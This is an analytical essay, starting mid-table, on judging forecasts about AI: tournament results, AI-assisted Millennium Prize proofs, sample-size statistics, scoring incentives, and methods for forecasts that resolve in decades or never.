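| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

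The forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench, and badly on revenue and public opinion, which fits Nardo's argument. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a months-old starting figure of $4.7 billion, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

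Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and all three resolved yes. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, because of the 30% forecast. The fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

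People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same over a year of forecasts as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either group's view of when such machines will arrive.

In October 2026 Todd compared a wider range of forecasters over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI researchers underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts on the same panel. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.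 But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Todd mostly compares central estimates with results and takes the company leaders' views from their public statements, so this ranking is less rigorous than a tournament's. It also depends on who counts as a forecaster. AI Digest's readers had predicted the 2025 FrontierMath result almost exactly, months before Todd's panel made forecasts for 2026 that were too low. Todd's explanation of the errors is still useful. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were all too low.

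### A 5% forecast that came true

Mathematics produced the largest surprise. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, and only one had been solved before this year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of AI solving one that year.

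On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). OpenAI said the agents took 88 hours and a computer-checked version took another 17 (quoted in Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Two organisations that specialise in computer-checked proofs endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

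On a plain reading, the forecast therefore resolved yes in September, and the Riemann proof only confirmed it. A 5% forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.95², or 0.9025, and a log penalty of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If no problem had been solved by the end of the year, the penalties would have been 0.0025 and about 0.05.

However, Alexander does not quote the question, and its wording could reverse the result. Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. A market listed in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* requires the Clay Institute to announce an award.

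| What has to happen | Forecast in mid-2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | 5% | Yes |
| AI solves one independently, with a journal publication | Median December 2035 | Needs a journal publication |
| The Clay Institute awards a prize before 2027 | 3% | No award, and too early for one |

According to MathWorld, the institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so neither result can win a prize before late 2028. The market's rules also exclude counterexamples unless a particular market allows them, which could rule out the Navier-Stokes result even after that date. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that Alpöge described proposing the initial strategy for the Riemann proof and working with the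 AI for about six weeks. This is a difficulty for the Metaculus question because the AI was hardly operating independently.

One miss proves little, but this one is more worrying because forecasters erred in the same direction on the olympiad, FrontierMath and revenue.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, its test of general forecasting (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

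Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. A good general forecasting record is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Some experts told Alexander that AI questions posed no special problem, and they could be right if the misses all come from one or two surprises about the pace of progress.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and the difference between their Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, an assumed but plausible figure. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√n, so a true gap of 0.03 equals two standard errors when n is about 180. With that many questions, the better forecaster has only about a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant lead. Raising that chance to 80% takes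 about 350 questions.

The AI records contain too few questions to reliably separate forecasters whose scores are close. With 64 questions, the standard error is 0.025, so the Metaculus community's lead of 0.043 over always forecasting 50% was about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. With the tournament's 38 questions, the gap between two people's scores would have to exceed about 0.065 to reach that threshold. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster whose forecasts contain a lot of random error still beats a perfect forecaster 24% of the time over 50 questions.

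AI questions are also far from independent, as Todd's errors showed. If the score differences on any two questions have correlation r, then n questions are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is just 0.05, 180 questions are worth about 18 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that above 20. Adding a tenth mathematics benchmark therefore helps very little. Questions from different years and on different subjects help more, because they do not all depend on whether one trend continued.

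### Who chooses the questions

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had come due, and only the one about an olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses included Hinton's claim about radiologists and Musk's about AI smarter than any human. A reader would conclude from this list that people exaggerate AI progress, but from Todd's article that they underestimate it. Both conclusions may be right for the forecasts each source chose, since bold claims attract attention and panels of forecasters tend to be cautious.

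Giving all forecasters the same questions ensures that nobody gets an easier set, but does not make the set representative. If all the questions are about benchmarks, people who expect fast progress will score better whenever benchmarks rise quickly, and the scores may reveal little about who understands regulation or jobs.

Even a fixed list of questions can mislead while some are still open. By 2021, seven of 41 Metaculus questions about when some AI development would happen had resolved, six of them early. This doesn't establish that forecasters expected progress to be too slow, because developments that were running later than forecast might not have happened yet. An organiser can avoid this bias by scoring every question up to the same date, including those where nothing has happened.

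### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Forecasters may care more about winning than about their expected score. Sempere and Alex Lawsen argued in 2021 that rank-based prizes and the freedom to choose when to forecast can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule.

In a hypothetical contest, 100 entrants forecast ten independent events, and the best Brier score wins the only prize. Everyone believes that each event has an 80% chance. If they all report 80%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one entrant instead reports 95% for every event, her expected score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825, but she beats all the others if at least nine of the events happen, which has a probability of 38%. If the events depended on a single trend and all happened or failed together, she would win 80% of the time. Contests about AI are therefore especially vulnerable, because their questions tend to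 depend on shared trends, and a winner's confident forecasts may reflect the incentive to win the prize more than the winner's beliefs.

The simplest remedy is to pay everyone in proportion to their score. If there must be a single prize, the organiser can hold a lottery in which each entrant's chance is (1 + the others' average Brier score − their own)/100. In the example, exaggerating would lower the entrant's chance from 1% to about 0.98%. Honest forecasting is again the best strategy, but the lottery barely rewards skill, which may be why organisers prefer a leaderboard.

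If a site averages each person's score only over the days when they had a forecast in place, people can improve their averages by waiting until the answer is nearly obvious. The organiser can prevent this by collecting everyone's forecasts on the same date, or by using the crowd's forecast for any days a person missed. Using the crowd's forecast for skipped questions also keeps people from gaining by answering only the easy ones.

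## Scoring AI forecasts that resolve in decades or never

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when a panel of AI experts and superforecasters expected AGI to arrive, as of spring 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, in both cases assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Both groups gave that assumption a median chance of 80%, so an expert who held both median views would give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, not 50%.

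These forecasts are precise, but a government deciding in 2027 how to regulate AI can't wait until 2050 to learn whose were best. Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 are even harder to score, because anyone can score them only if humanity survives. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% but cares only about the score should therefore report 0%, even under a proper rule. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the study of such risks, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

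### The record of long-range forecasts

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that we can learn little from past exercises. Many old forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Others were exact but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and few studies compared their forecasts with a simple rule such as extending the trend. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because nobody seemed to plan to check their forecasts.

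Grading can go wrong even when the forecast is clear. Muehlhauser commissioned a study that treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study scored it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Tetlock's early work avoided most of these problems, and Muehlhauser found that accuracy in it fell less on longer-range forecasts than he had assumed. The experts' calibration score worsened only from 0.023 on forecasts one or two years ahead to 0.026 on longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. Their score for telling likely events from unlikely ones, where higher is better, fell from 0.027 to 0.021.

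Some of the project's questions had much longer deadlines. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same and also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), after the last ones came due in 2022. The 25-year Brier scores were as follows.

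| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the base rate | Always giving 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The base rate is how often the events actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance, so beating it is impressive. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over other forecasters.

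The study is small, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Its 25-year nuclear results depend on five positive answers, all from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. The study is therefore good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but weak evidence about AI, which has changed a great deal in the past five years.

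### Scoring the years that have passed

A forecast for 2050 usually implies something about 2026, so an organiser could start scoring it now. Scoring only the events that have already happened is a mistake, because it can favour forecasters who expect events too early. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 products that fail at random times and five forecasters with different knowledge and biases. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. Scored only on those products, a forecaster who always expected failures too early got 0.237, better than the 0.315 of an unbiased forecaster with the same information.

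The remedy is again to score every case up to the same cut-off date. For the CRPS, this means stopping the sum at that date. The shortened score is still proper for the years it covers, so forecasters have no reason to misreport their probabilities for those years. However, it gives them no incentive to think about later years.

Medians can be scored in a similar way, by treating any date after the cut-off as the cut-off. This doesn't work for mean dates, because two people may agree about every year up to 2026 and still have different means if they disagree about later years, and no evidence from before the cut-off can distinguish between them. Even for medians, the method is of little use here. In 2026 the experts' 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047 both count as "after 2026", so they tie, and they will keep tying for two decades unless AGI arrives and the cut-off passes 2047. A full set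 of yearly probabilities is much more informative.

Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology applied these scores to floods and strong winds, but the arithmetic is the same for AI. Suppose that at the start of 2023 forecaster A gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of that year and added ten percentage points for each later year. Forecaster B started at 1% and added one point a year. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, A's penalties are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which sum to 0.30, while B's sum to 0.003.

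| What happens | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2026 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| No AGI by the end of 2027 | 0.55 | 0.0055 |
| AGI in 2027, scored to the end of 2027 | 0.55 | 0.9055 |
| AGI in 2027, scored to the end of 2030 | 0.84 | 3.50 |

At the end of 2026, B's total is a hundredth of A's, so anyone using the scores to choose an adviser would choose B. The arrival of AGI in 2027 reverses the ranking, and B then falls further behind each year because B had also thought AGI unlikely by 2028, 2029 and 2030.

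The same thing could have happened with the forecasts of nuclear war that Tetlock collected in 1997. Nuclear specialists gave a war within ten years a 5% chance, and the other forecasters gave it 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others. They recommend the log score for rare disasters, but it also favours the lower probability until a disaster happens.

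Early scores are more useful when events recur. The Bureau of Meteorology compared two flood forecasting systems at eight places on 665 occasions, and could distinguish their performance even though no minor flood occurred within the seven-day forecast on more than 81% of those occasions. AGI, by contrast, will arrive at most once. An organiser can get more data by adding other dated AI milestones, though many of them will depend on the same trends.

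### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need an outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into two groups that can't communicate, and paying each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully should do the same, since careful people are likely to reach similar answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

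Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can agree on an answer other than the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all repeat 100 million from a quick web search, or all build careful models and say 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three will always do the careful work, and that careful work leads to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well to win.

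The first experiment used questions that would soon resolve, so the researchers could check whether the method harmed accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy did not matter.

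Scores are in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better. The median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for people rewarded for matching the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two were statistically indistinguishable. So reciprocal scoring made people try harder, though rewarding accuracy worked slightly better when the researchers scored each person's whole range of estimates instead of the central one (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03). However, the superforecasters they were trying to match were competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would resolve within weeks. On a question about 2050, neither group's forecasts could be checked against the outcome until then.

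The second experiment is closer to the intended use. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or bundles of policies, most of which would never be tried in that form. The teams' rankings of the policies correlated at 0.83. Both teams expected the most from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which would save more than 40,000 lives in 2020 according to the combined forecasts. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but only weakly supported stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

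The forecasters also estimated total deaths without any new policy, which could be checked against the actual figure. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000, so two groups can agree closely and still make the same error.

This is the main worry about using the method for AI, because the scored record contains shared errors of this kind. Suppose someone had believed 30% when the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold. Under reciprocal scoring with the superforecasters as the other group, reporting 30% would have received a penalty of (0.30 − 0.023)², or 0.077, while reporting 2.3% would have received none. Scored against the actual outcome, the honest report of 30% has a Brier score of 0.49 and the strategic report of 2.3% has a score of 0.95.

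Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records are unlikely to be biased, and that large teams will find information that one member might miss. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.5%. But people who read the same sources and trust the same trends don't search independently. In an anonymous survey after the second experiment, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, by about 15% on average.

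### Letting a future panel decide

Some questions about AI have no agreed measurement, but an organiser can settle them by asking people later, which is called intersubjective resolution. Muehlhauser describes an early case on Metaculus, which asked whether there would be fairly convincing evidence for a disputed form of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. Two named judges would decide, and three physicists would vote if the judges disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question similarly asks for the chance that more than half of the institute's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

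A forecast of this kind combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, and the institute confused the two in 2025. Its report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. The blogger titotal explained the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, after another forum user noticed the problem.

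Suppose a panellist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, she expects 85% of the panel to say so, and if it isn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway. The survey used squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two cases weighted by their chances:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

She should therefore answer 35%, although she believes 23%. If she had answered 23%, her belief in rapid progress would have been under 5%, because 0.046 × 85% + 0.954 × 20% is about 23%. With other assumptions about the panel, the same answer would imply a different belief.

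The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It did not think the error affected the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that the error concerned one question out of 18. But the question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it, so the corrected figure probably still combines answers based on different readings of the question.

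Ezra Karger, an economist at the institute, defended asking about the panel. Researchers can score such a forecast in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. Asking about the panel also stops a stubborn panellist from settling the matter by his own opinion. Titotal proposes asking two questions, one about the panellist's own probability and a scorable one about the panel. This makes the survey longer, but it would have prevented the error.

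The AGI question avoids part of the problem because it asks for a probability, not a share. It still depends on the panel existing and on its future judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the panel as a three-year project, so someone would have to keep it going, or replace its members, for decades. People who join in 2045 may also have a different idea of what a professional does.

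### Early questions about distant outcomes

Another approach is to look for questions that resolve soon and whose answers should change people's minds about later events. The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional trees for this. A tree starts from a distant outcome, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and branches into nearer events, with a probability of the outcome on each branch.

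Suppose a forecaster thinks a warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing by 2030, and that catastrophe is 20% likely if it appears and 5% likely if it doesn't. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. By her own estimates, learning whether the sign appears would improve her expected Brier score on catastrophe by 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.20 − 0.05)², or about 0.0047. Another question, also with a 30% chance of a yes, might move her only to 10.2% if the answer is yes and 9.2% if it is no. The same formula gives an improvement of 0.000021, so the warning sign is 225 times as informative.

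Branches can also distinguish forecasters whose overall forecasts agree. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons by 2007. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The regime survived and tested a weapon in 2006, so both overall forecasts have a Brier score of 0.67. Only separate scores for the two questions show that the first forecaster understood the weapons programme and the second understood the regime.

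For AI, however, the last branch is the one that matters, and nobody can score it in time. In the institute's 2026 survey, for example, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. We will soon know who was closest, but that won't tell us whether 2047 is a better date for AGI than 2050 unless the forecasters have said in advance how the result would change their dates. A good score on the early branches also doesn't establish who is right about the last one, because short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

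People are also good at explaining away results they dislike. Tetlock and colleagues found that believers and sceptics about long-range forecasting could each accommodate almost any evidence, because neither side had said how much it would change its mind. They suggest that opposing camps negotiate reputational bets, writing down beforehand how much each result should change their views. A conditional tree can record these commitments but can't enforce them.

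Branches that involve policy also need careful reading. Karger and colleagues point out that a forecaster may expect more deaths in a world with a mask mandate even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, someone may give AI catastrophe a higher chance if governments pass strict safety laws, because governments are more likely to pass them when AI looks dangerous. To learn what the laws would do, the organiser has to ask about a law that takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged. That question can never fully resolve, because we can see the world with the law or without it, but not both.

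### Should unscorable probabilities guide policy?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no similar past events to take a frequency from and no accepted theory to calculate the probability with. They have to rely on judgment, and nobody can measure their skill at predicting an event of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on these estimates, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

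Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, had already answered a similar objection from Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events. They argue that governments can't prepare for every conceivable disaster, so they must set priorities, which depend on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. If governments had no way to dismiss far-fetched stories, anyone who could describe a catastrophe could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. They also ask what an American president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefers had raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether he would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a record of good scores.

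Arithmetic supports part of this reply. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and certainly prevent an AI disaster costing $10 trillion. On expected cost alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. Legislators who know these figures and reject the rule as too expensive are acting as if the chance were lower, even if they refuse to give a number.

But their decision implies only that the chance is below 0.1%. If serious estimates run from 1% to 20%, the rule is worth adopting under all of them, and nobody needs to know which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of policy. A rule costing $500 billion has a threshold of 5%, which falls within the range of estimates, so the decision depends on whom the legislators believe. The lack of a track record matters most in such cases. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of forecasting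 training and selection probably shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how quickly.
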